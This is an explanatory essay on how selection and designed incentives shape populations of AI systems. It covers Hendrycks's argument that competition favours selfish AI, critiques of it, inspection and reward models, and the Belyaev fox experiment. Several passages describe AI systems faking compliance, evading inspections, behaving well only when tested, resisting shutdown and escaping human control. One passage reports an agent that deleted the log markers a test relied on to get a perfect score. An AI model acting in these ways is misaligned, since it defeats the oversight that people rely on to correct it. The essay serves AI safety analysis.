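# Selection pressure on AI agents and incentives that favour benign systems

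## How selection works and how an incentive can reverse it

Selection is a change in how common different variants are, which happens because some leave more copies or stay in use longer than others. Biologists developed the idea for living things, but it doesn't require genes or cells, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers produce many versions of an AI system. They and their customers copy and build on some versions and drop the rest. If the versions that leave the most copies also mislead people, harmful systems can become common without anyone wanting that.

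Some researchers expect this outcome. Others reply that people choose which systems survive and can make survival more likely for benign ones, meaning systems that serve people's interests and accept correction, even when no one is checking. Both expectations go back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler. In his 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*, he predicted that machines would come to rule the world, but also supposed that they would treat people kindly because machines would depend on people.

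Fitness here means the number of copies or successors a variant leaves relative to others. A chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them has high fitness whether or not the flattery helps them. A selfish trait is one that spreads an AI system or increases its influence at people's expense, even if the system doesn't intend this. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which systems are copied, used or dropped: developers, users, regulators, or an environment that nobody manages.

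### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can operate comes from evolutionary biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differences in fitness), and the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too (inheritance). The population evolves while these conditions hold. In a 1985 restatement quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin instead required offspring to resemble their parents in the traits themselves, and called the conditions necessary and sufficient.

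Selection requires neither genes nor scarcity. Traits can be inherited through culture instead, and two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth still undergo selection if one divides faster.

Variation among AI models is easy to find. A model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and other developers can train it further (fine-tune it), compress it, or merge it with another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives across a family tree of five generations. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected with inheritance. Surprisingly, siblings were more alike than parent and child. Laufer and colleagues infer that models change fast and in common directions, such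 as towards English-only use and shorter documentation. They compared labels and documentation rather than behaviour, so whether models inherit traits like honesty remains an open question.

The definition of a copy is partly a matter of choice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a copy as a running instance, measured as a fixed amount of computing power, and a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year. Under these definitions, a model is fit if it brings in the revenue and attention that support more instances in the next cycle.

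An agent is a model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and the software can vary too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which agents rewrite their own code and later generations inherit the successful changes. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. In the companion paper's simulations, a population needed about 145 generations after a change in the environment to close 99% of the resulting gap in its growth rate through selection alone, but about 22 when individuals could pass on what they had learned.

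Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, can also evolve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys methods that treat prompts as genes. A program scores each prompt on a task and keeps the best, and a language model then rewords those or merges two into one. *GEPA* (2025) describes a more directed method, in which a language model uses written feedback on each attempt to propose better instructions.

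*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI does not naturally have the heritable variation that Lewontin's conditions require, because many models are monolithic and cannot generate variants of themselves. This seems true of a single frozen model but not of the population of models, since developers supply the variation on Hugging Face and Lewontin's conditions don't require variants to arise by accident.

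The more serious worry is that the three conditions make selection possible but leave open how strong it is and what it favours. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks starts from these conditions when he argues that selection will favour selfish AI. But Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions are a minimal definition, which a population can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Most animals inherit their traits from their parents with small changes, whereas AI developers borrow improvements from rival lineages and sometimes replace a design wholesale. The more they do this, the less competition between lineages explains about how AI systems change.

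### The Price equation

To say how strong selection is, one needs some way of separating its effect from everything else that changes a population. The theorist George Price published an equation in 1970 that does this:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}},\, z\right) + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the amount of some trait in a system, $w$ is that system's fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a system and the average of its copies. The change in the average trait is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term is the average of $\Delta z$, with more weight on systems that leave more copies.

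Suppose half the systems in a population are harmful ($z = 1$) and half benign ($z = 0$), and each harmful system leaves 1.10 copies for every 1.00 that a benign one leaves. The selection term is then +2.4 percentage points. If copying is exact, the transmission term is zero and the harmful share rises from 50% to 52.4%. If safety training instead turns 5% of the harmful variant's copies benign each round, the transmission term is −2.6 points, which slightly outweighs selection. The harmful share then falls gradually towards 45%, where the two terms balance. People can therefore influence the harmful share by changing which systems get copied or what the copies are like, though they may not always be able to do both. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case where people allocate the computing power but the AIs design their successors.

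Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the equation is a mathematical identity. It divides a change into parts, and it can't forecast beyond one round unless someone supplies the fitnesses for the next. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, add that a trait can covary with fitness without causing it. If deceptive models spread only because they also happened to be more capable, the selection term for deception would be positive even though deception contributed nothing. A developer who could separate the two traits could then remove the deception without losing fitness.

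### Systems, firms, or both

Selection can act on AI systems, on the firms that make them, or on both, and selection at one level can oppose selection at the other. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle inside its cells crowds out the normal one, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among moulds opposes it.

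Something similar could happen with firms. Suppose two firms run 100 systems each, with 20 harmful systems at the careful firm and 80 at the careless one. Inside each firm, a harmful system leaves 10% more copies than a benign one. But customers leave the careless firm, which cuts the copies of all its systems by a fifth. After one round, the harmful share has risen from 20% to 21.6% at the careful firm and from 80% to 81.5% at the careless one. Across the two firms together, it has fallen from 50% to 49%.

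Okasha and Otsuka set out a version of the Price equation that splits the selection term into a within-group part and a between-group part. In the example, the within-group part adds about 1.5 points to the harmful share and the between-group part subtracts about 2.5. Biologists use the same split for altruism, which selection disfavours within groups but favours between them. If the careless firm had gained customers, say because it skipped slow safety checks and released earlier, both parts would have raised the harmful share.

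### A worked example

The effect of an incentive is easiest to see in a single population with two variants. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. As before, the harmful variant leaves 1.10 copies for every copy the benign one leaves.

*Models of Selection*, a University of British Columbia lecture, derives the standard result that, with constant fitnesses, the ratio of the two variants changes by the same factor every round. If the harmful variant starts at 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99 and has to grow 99-fold for the variant to reach half the population. Solving $1.10^n = 99$ gives $n \approx 48.2$, so the harmful variant passes half in round 49. It would be easy to overlook for much of that time, since its share is still just under 10% after 25 rounds. A variant stays rare for longer if its advantage is smaller or it starts out rarer. In an example from Barton (2016),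 a genetic variant that has a 1% advantage and starts at one in 100,000 takes over a thousand generations to become common, and spends only about a hundred of them at intermediate frequencies.

A designed incentive is a deliberate change to rewards, penalties or rules that alters which systems or developers do well. One example is an inspection that finds and removes a share $q$ of the harmful variants each round. This lowers their relative fitness from 1.10 to $1.10(1-q)$, which falls below 1 and reverses their advantage once $q$ exceeds about 9%. The inspection can therefore miss most of the harmful systems in any round and still drive them out, because the removals compound just as the copying does. At $q = 15\%$ the relative fitness is 0.935, and the harmful variant falls from half the population to 1% in about 69 rounds. Lewontin describes chemotherapy similarly, as a way to lower the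 relative fitness of cell lines that divide too fast.

A reward for benign systems can also reverse selection. In the model by Lo and Zhao, a system that serves people loses a fraction $c$ of its copies. People reward a system with probability $s$ if it serves them and $1-s$ if it does not, and the reward adds a fraction $B$ of a normal round's copies. Selection favours full alignment when $(2s-1)B \geq c$. If $c$ is 10% and people aim the reward correctly 80% of the time, the reward has to add about 17% extra copies. If they aim it correctly half the time or less, no reward is large enough. Sharing the gains from helpful systems with AI in general does not help either, because unhelpful systems benefit too.

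Either kind of incentive works only while it is in place. If the inspections stop when the harmful variant has fallen to 1%, its share returns to half within 49 rounds.

The larger the harmful variant's advantage, the more inspection it takes to suppress it. If the harmful variant leaves $a$ copies for every copy the benign variant leaves, the break-even share is $1 - 1/a$, which is 9% for a 10% advantage, 33% for a 50% advantage, and 50% for a variant that leaves twice as many copies.

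Reliable detection is separate from severe punishment, and it includes not penalising benign systems by mistake. At $q = 15\%$, a false-alarm rate above 6.5% would give the advantage back to the harmful variant. Lo and Zhao find a related problem with severe penalties. In their numerical example, a system loses 10% of its copies by complying, 15% by faking compliance and 20% by escaping human control, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Genuine compliance does best only if the penalty removes between roughly 12% and 56% of a condemned system's copies. With a weaker penalty, systems do better by ignoring people. With a stronger one, they do best by faking compliance, because evaluators still penalise some compliant systems by mistake but never penalise the fakers.

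Inspections can also favour harmful variants that avoid detection. Suppose a harder-to-find variant, for which $q$ is only 5%, makes up 1% of systems when inspections begin, with benign and ordinary harmful systems splitting the rest equally. The harder-to-find variant's relative fitness is $1.10 \times 0.95 = 1.045$, so it spreads under the same inspections that are eliminating the ordinary version. After 69 rounds the ordinary version has almost disappeared, and removals have fallen from about 8% of systems per round to under 2%. But 30% of systems are still harmful, nearly all of them the harder-to-find kind, and their share is rising. A selector who watched only the removals would wrongly conclude that the policy had worked.

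Being hard to find gave no advantage before the inspections started. Lewontin reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy in a test tube. An ordinary type and a mutant both doubled every minute until experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying. The ordinary type then took 4.1 minutes to double, and the mutant took 2.0.

How often such variants appear in AI has to be measured, and it depends on the gap between what the selector wants and the visible trait, which the selector can observe and reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine has already produced one. Its developers were testing for agents that falsely report having used a tool, and Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant agent got a perfect score by deleting the log markers the test relied on.

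## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the main case for the pessimistic view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition will spread AI agents that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. He wrote the paper within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI agents could do little work unaided, so most of it is a forecast.

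The argument has four premises: AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, competition between firms and between states makes that selection strong, strong selection tends to produce selfish traits, and selfish AIs that are more capable than people are dangerous.

Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, qualifies because it drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless also qualifies, as does one that helps to build AIs that perform better but are harder to understand. This definition is so broad that some selfish AI is close to certain to arrive, but it also covers ordinary office software that replaces clerks, so much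 selfish AI would fall well short of a catastrophe.

### The four premises

The premise about Lewontin's conditions is the easiest to accept. Hendrycks expects many different AIs because armies, companies and individuals want different things, and because several varied models together usually predict better than one. He uses "inheritance" loosely, to include developers reusing designs, data and training environments that worked before, even when they train a new model from scratch. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others. He lists traits that could raise adoption, including being useful, only appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and acquiring resources. He concludes that selection is assured and that only its intensity is in question. This premise doesn't by itself give a reason to expect harm, since being useful is one of the traits that could be selected.

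The intensity of selection depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are, and how hard their makers compete. Hendrycks's evidence for strong competition is mostly historical. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching 200 million moves a second, using rules that people could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to follow. Language models then developed abilities that their makers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Corporate investment in AI grew from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021.

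This history is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It's much weaker evidence that harmful systems outcompete benign ones, since an opaque system can still serve people well.

Hendrycks also describes how people who see the danger might hand over control anyway. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), a magazine essay, imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant begins by drafting emails. After months without an error it runs the inbox, and later it has access to the bank accounts, because supervision takes time and rivals who supervise less are pulling ahead. In the paper's military version, commanders accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they expect certain defeat without them. Hendrycks thinks people mostly choose what competition forces them to, so he sees little point in separating artificial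 selection, where people choose, from natural selection. He counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reject this step and think AI development has more in common with the domestication of animals.

Hendrycks first uses animals to support the premise that selection produces selfish traits. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and by one estimate this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. He then applies the same reasoning to agents that work under different rules. Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one never breaks the law and the other breaks it whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. The lawbreaker has every option that the law-abiding agent has, and more. It should therefore do at least as well,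 provided that it judges the risk of detection correctly and that the selector looks only at results. These are large provisos, since a company that learned of its agent's attitude to the law might drop the agent even if it had behaved perfectly so far.

In the most extreme form of the argument, which Hendrycks calls fitness convergence, AIs can edit their own values. AIs that care about anything besides their own propagation then lose ground to those that don't, until the survivors value nothing else. This would happen only if competition stayed fierce and AIs could rewrite themselves without anyone undoing the changes.

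The last premise is that selfish AIs would be dangerous once they were more capable than people. Hendrycks notes that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have about 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. The premise only requires AIs to become more capable by some route, so it doesn't depend on this comparison, which is between components rather than whole minds. He adds that people would come to depend on AIs in power grids and finance, and would find them too disruptive to switch off. This is also a form of selection, because people switch off the systems that are easy to switch off and the others remain.

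Hendrycks expects many AI systems to gradually erode human influence, after which people live on as a "second-class species". Earlier accounts of AI risk often featured a single system that acquires a bad goal through a flaw in training and suddenly seizes power. In his view, a small amount of misalignment isn't fatal, but some is inevitable because selection never stops.

### Why cooperation may not extend to people

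Selection also produces organisms that help others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and in some bacteria that live in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that biologists and philosophers use to explain cooperation and argues that none will reliably protect people from AIs.

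Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity means helping in order to earn a good reputation, which brings help from third parties. In both cases, helping benefits the helper only if the expected return is greater than what the helper gives up. Hendrycks accepts that this could keep AIs cooperative while they are about as capable as people. Later, he argues, people would have little to offer that AIs couldn't get more easily from each other. He points out that, for much the same reason, people rarely cooperate with ravens. Hendrycks thinks that machines will need people only temporarily, which is a direct answer to Samuel Butler's hope that this need would make them kind.

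Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for a gene for helping to spread:

$$r \times b > c$$

Here $r$ is the relatedness between helper and recipient, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $c$ is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling ($r = 1/2$) can raise three more satisfies the rule, since $rb$ is 1.5, which is greater than 1. If it did the same for a cousin ($r = 1/8$), $rb$ would be only 0.375. Hendrycks's paper states the inequality backwards, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion. An AI's relatedness to a person is close to zero, because saving the person doesn't save the AI's information. Exact copies of one model have a relatedness of 1 to each other, so any sacrifice that gains more copies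 than it loses would satisfy the rule. Kin selection could make AIs very loyal to one another, and Hendrycks expects this to work against people.

Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of people and AIs would lose to a group made up only of AIs unless the people added something. Group selection also tends to make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops. Selection between groups does work in people's favour when customers leave a careless AI firm, but only because people are doing the selecting.

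Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent AIs would reason their way to better morals. That would require three things, and he doubts each of them: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and that AIs that know them act on them. A utilitarian AI, which tries to maximise total wellbeing, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. A Kantian AI, which treats every reasoning being as an end in itself, would refrain from killing people but might not care how well they live. People often know what is right but don't do it, and AIs might do the same.

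Hendrycks makes a good case that nobody should rely on these mechanisms to arise on their own, but he doesn't rule out people building some of them deliberately. For example, if people kept control of the electricity and computing power that AIs need, reciprocity would work for longer.

### Incentives, consciences and institutions

Hendrycks is more hopeful about mechanisms that people would design, though he thinks that each has gaps and recommends using several together.

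Incentives here are mainly training objectives, the scores that training pushes a system to increase. They have to reward the behaviour people want, and Hendrycks gives several examples of incentives that failed to do so. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, because the targets earned points and finishing the race didn't. According to a story about colonial Delhi, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them, and they released the snakes when the government cancelled the bounty.

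Better scoring wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a system can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions when it detected an emissions test. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggressors for thousands of generations without eliminating aggression, because aggressive people restrain themselves when punishment is likely. Similarly, training can act only on differences in behaviour that appear during training.

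Even an objective that works as intended can do damage. A perfectly agreeable AI companion might leave its user unable to cope with other people, and an AI that locked in today's moral views would preserve their mistakes. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be correct, such as 40% for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics. The delegates bargain before they vote. The utilitarians might agree not to replace humanity if the Kantians agree to maximise people's wellbeing. Hendrycks says this would lower the odds of a catastrophe but wouldn't guarantee a good result.

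Hendrycks describes an artificial conscience as a separate module that assesses each action an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It has to keep the agent's behaviour acceptable when no one is watching. He reports some success with such modules, but they protect people only if the agent cannot disable them.

A related idea is to check an AI's statements against its internal beliefs, which would expose lies if researchers could read those beliefs reliably. Hendrycks argues that even then, the check could miss a dangerous plan that the AI sincerely believes is safe. People deceive themselves in this way. In one survey, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. Researchers could also train one neural network to search another for harmful functions, although Hendrycks concedes that the networks may be too complicated for this to work.

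Institutions are necessary because agents with good objectives can still produce a bad outcome together, just as fishers who each want a decent catch can deplete a fishery. Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, supported by people, that would stop any single AI from seizing power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The proposal is modelled on what Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the weaker members of a human group unite against a would-be tyrant.

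The Leviathan has to be stronger than any one AI, which it may not be if power is as concentrated among AIs as wealth is among people. It also must not turn on humanity. Hendrycks admits that helping AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they then colluded against people. He suggests making them depend on people, for instance by designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. In nature, algae living inside corals give the corals up to 90% of the organic material they make, in return for shelter and nutrients. But people would have to impose the AIs' dependence artificially, and Hendrycks expects selection to eventually produce AIs that get around it, so he regards it as a way to gain time.

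He also wants governments to approve AI systems before release, as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years under this regime. But aviation rules mostly followed crashes, and AI rules would have to come before a disaster. They would also need international agreement, because competition between countries would otherwise weaken them. The paper ends with calls for more safety research, for no AI rights in the next several decades, and for cooperation between companies and between nations to "extinguish competitive pressures".

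Hendrycks compares his remedies to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. If each of three checks misses 20% of harmful systems at random, only 0.8% get past all three. But if the same 20% can recognise every check and behave well during it, the full 20% get through. Deceptive systems are most likely to defeat several checks at once, so the method is weakest against the systems that worry Hendrycks most.

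### Cowen's objection and a market model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wondered how verbal arguments could justify Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom, which Cowen reported as over 80%. Cowen wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. He made a similar demand of AI safety researchers on the podcast EconTalk, which led to a prediction market, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, on whether he would acknowledge such a model by October 2023.

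Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people, at least for a while, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Few people look for ruthless employees, so he saw no reason to assume that they will want ruthless AIs. He also wanted the model to include contracts that tie AIs' rewards to results. In the standard theory, an employer can give an agent that doesn't mind risk the full gain from its effort, and the agent then works as hard as the employer would like. Agents that dislike risk do less, but usually still do a fair amount. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them. Cowen also complained that the paper's discussion of incentives relied on odd anecdotes, and thought the cobra story was probably false.

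The point about human choice exposes a gap, because the paper never estimates how often people would choose a ruthless system. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a system can please people without serving them, and Hendrycks had already said that AIs that only appear useful are among the likely winners. Contracts have a similar weakness, since they can reward only results the employer can observe.

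The economists Ely and Szentes produced a model of roughly this kind the following January. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a competitive economy in which software divides each firm's output between consumer goods and new machines that run the same software. Efficient software makes just enough new machines to keep production going. A mutant that makes slightly more machines produces more copies of itself and leaves fewer goods for people.

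If buyers can see the software perfectly, they pay less for the self-promoting machines, firms use them less, and the mutants die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance, the market fails to eliminate the mutants, however accurate the signal is. Ely and Szentes show that as mutations get smaller, their reproductive advantage shrinks in proportion to their size, but the market's penalty shrinks much faster. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

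Suppose, for illustration, that a mutation of size $\epsilon$ brings an advantage of $\epsilon$ and a penalty of $20\epsilon^2$. A 10% mutation gains 10% and loses 20%, so the market removes it. A 1% mutation gains 1% and loses 0.2%, so it spreads. Monitoring five times as good raises the penalty to $100\epsilon^2$, which stops the 1% mutation from spreading, but a 0.5% mutation still spreads.

This partly answers Cowen. People choose the machines in this model, and prices that depend on performance work much like his contracts. But nobody in the model can recall a machine or change its software, and there is no regulator. The result also concerns which equilibrium is stable, not how long the economy takes to reach it. Since the market penalises all but small mutations, that could take a very long time. In the invented example, the 1% mutation has a net advantage of 0.8% and needs about 577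 rounds to grow from 1% of machines to half, compared with 49 for a variant with a 10% advantage.

### Three claims of increasing strength

When Hendrycks lays out the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential AIs selfish, but by the conclusion he uses the stronger wording that AIs "will likely be selfish". The four premises support three distinct claims to very different degrees.

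The weakest claim is that selfish traits have some advantage, other things equal. Lewontin's conditions and the argument that a less constrained agent has more options are enough to support it, at least where the selector judges by results. It's hard to deny that a willingness to cheat sometimes helps. In the previous section's example, the advantage is that a harmful variant leaves 1.10 copies for every copy a benign variant leaves, before anyone inspects it.

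A stronger claim is that the advantage persists under realistic incentives. For this to hold, the premise about competition must also be true, reciprocity and the other cooperative mechanisms must fail, and remedies must let enough harmful variants through. An inspection that removed 15% of harmful variants each round would reverse a 10% advantage, so Hendrycks would need to show that the advantage is large or that detection is poor. His examples of failed incentives show that failure is possible, but not how common it is, because he chose them for having failed. His own aviation example counts against the claim, since airlines compete hard and deaths still fell by 95%. But an AI may be able to hide a selfish trait, whereas nobody can hide a plane crash. The best theoretical support for the claim comes from Ely and Szentes, for an economy in which market prices are the only control.

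The strongest claim is that selfish systems come to dominate before people can reverse the trend. This requires everything above to hold, AIs to become more capable than people or too hard to remove, and all of it to happen quickly. The speed depends heavily on the length of a generation. If a round of selection is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at a few months to a year, then 49 rounds take between 12 and 49 years, and people have many chances to step in. Hendrycks's fictional scenario has AIs modifying themselves up to thousands of times an hour, and at a thousand rounds an hour the same 49 rounds take about three minutes. But a modification counts as a round of selection only once something has tested the new version and copied or dropped it, and for most work that matters to people, finding out whether a system did well takes longer than a few seconds. Hendrycks's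 paper gives reasons to worry that the claim is true but very little evidence for it.

### Hendrycks's later position

Hendrycks kept to the argument for some time. In his May 2023 essay, he wrote that people were "still in command" but wouldn't regain control once they had handed it over. He joined Elon Musk's company xAI that year, and said in TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks* that competitive pressures were still "the largest risk factor". His lecture slides (Hendrycks, 2024) repeat that selection makes some misalignment inevitable. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), makes the same general argument, and its section *Evolutionary Pressures* presents selfish AI as the default expectation.

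His more recent work puts the emphasis elsewhere. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, still warns that economic forces could gradually erode human influence, and cites the 2023 paper for it. He argues that control can't be the whole answer, because an AI that people merely confine has no reason to stay loyal once the confinement fails. He proposes "identity engineering", which means giving AIs reasons of their own to want people to flourish. An AI of this kind would try to maximise

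$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \cdot w(i)$$

where $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$ and $c_u(i)$ measures how much of the AI's own pattern $u$ that individual carries. Memories and projects that an AI shares with one particular person count for a lot. Knowledge that millions of other systems also have counts for little.

The formula resembles the left side of Hamilton's rule, with shared history in place of shared genes. In 2023 Hendrycks argued that kinship couldn't protect people because AIs and people are too different. He now suggests that people could deliberately create something like kinship through long, private relationships with personal AIs. In 2023 he also expected competitive AIs to end up valuing only their own fitness, whereas *Eigenism* predicts that highly capable AIs will naturally come to care about the wellbeing of those they are connected to. But the older argument still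 applies to the new proposal. If loyalty to particular people leads to fewer copies of an AI, selection will work against that loyalty unless the selector rewards it.

*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, September 2026) criticises people in the AI industry who welcome replacement by AI as the next step in evolution, and describes their position as surrender to "fitness-maximization". Hendrycks considers utilitarians at AI companies the greater threat, because they might risk human extinction to create enormous numbers of happy AIs, and he wants the government to limit their influence. This makes developers' beliefs a central cause of how AI turns out, whereas in the 2023 paper's fictional scenario the designers' intentions quickly become irrelevant.

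## Foxes bred for tameness and insects that resist pesticides

In the argument about AI, Hendrycks points to lions and parasites, while Boudry and Friederich point to domesticated animals. Biologists also have long records of populations that people selected deliberately, and the outcome depended heavily on who controlled the breeding. Geneticists in Siberia chose which foxes could breed and had friendly ones within a few years. Farmers who grow insecticidal crops kill most of the insects that eat them but can't choose which survivors mate, and many pests have become resistant.

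### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started the fox experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959, and Lyudmila Trut soon became its lead researcher. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, explains that Belyaev wanted to know why so many domesticated species have floppy ears, curly tails and mottled coats, even though people bred them for purposes as different as transport and food. He guessed that early breeders always chose the calmest animals, and that the other traits came with the genes for calmness.

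The team began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Experimenters put a hand into each fox's cage, scored its reaction, and chose the parents of the next generation by that score alone. Dugatkin says the tamest 10% were allowed to breed. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* gives roughly consistent figures of about 5% of males and 20% of females.

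Within six generations, which took six years, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when people left. These foxes were a small minority at first, but Dugatkin reports that they later became the vast majority.

The speed is less surprising given how few foxes bred. Breeders predict the effect of selection with a standard formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

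Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on, and $R$ is the resulting change in the average per generation. Breeding from the top 5% of males and 20% of females puts the parents about 1.7 standard deviations above average. If $h^2$ were one third (an illustrative figure), average tameness would rise by almost 0.6 standard deviations each generation. After six generations, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one in 3,700 of the founders, assuming the spread of scores stayed the same. This needs no new mutations, because breeding combines gene variants that were scattered among the founders.

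Other traits changed too. In less than a decade, some of the tame foxes had floppy ears and curly tails, and by the fifteenth generation their stress hormones had fallen to about half the level in wild foxes. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which selection on one trait shifts others that are genetically associated with it. The association can arise because one gene affects several traits (pleiotropy), or because genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together (linkage). Suppose foxes that inherit one extra point of tameness also inherit, on average, five fewer units of a stress hormone. Breeding for four more points of tameness will then lower the hormone by about 20 units, even if the breeders never measure it.

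One hypothesis is that selection for tameness reduces the number of neural crest cells that migrate through the embryo to the glands, skin, cartilage and bone. Having fewer of these migrating cells could produce calmer animals with white patches and floppy ears.

### The dispute over the founding foxes

Belyaev's experiment began with farmed foxes, though people often tell the story as if they were wild. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. Most captive foxes there would not breed at first, and mothers often ate their young. The breeders selected for coat colour and, probably without meaning to, for calm animals, which had more offspring. A promoter of the fur industry shipped 65 pairs to Russia in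 1928. Researchers tested 24 of the experiment's foxes and found that the DNA inherited through the mother's line was Canadian in all of them. Photographs and records show friendly foxes, white spots and the occasional floppy ear in Canada decades before Belyaev began.

Lord and colleagues then set out three criteria for showing that selection for tameness caused a trait. The trait should appear, or quickly become more common, when the selection starts. It should be significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one, and within the selected population, tamer foxes should be more likely to have it. No trait in the fox data met all three criteria. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%, but nobody had shown that tamer individuals were more likely to have them. Ears that were slow to stand up, the most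 famous trait, occurred in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. Both populations were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences. The experimenters also knew which traits Belyaev expected, which could have biased their scoring.

Trut disputed this in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She accepted that some of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but said they made up less than 10%. Trut and others also replied in print. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) responded in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* that the link between tameness and the other traits still lacked evidence.

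On balance, later work has helped the critics. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which Trut co-authored, found that the Novosibirsk foxes do not differ meaningfully in their genetic origins from other farmed foxes and are among the most genetically diverse captive populations, which somewhat weakens chance as an explanation. But *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that a separate line of foxes the Russian team bred for aggression has some of the same physical traits. Life in a cage may therefore explain some of what Belyaev attributed to tameness.

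The criticism weakens the claim about ears and tails much more than the claim about behaviour. Lord and colleagues agree that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social behaviour, and argue only that breeders were concentrating variation that already existed. This is compatible with Trut's figure, because a population in which fewer than a tenth of animals are calm can still contain enough genetic variation to produce one in which most are friendly.

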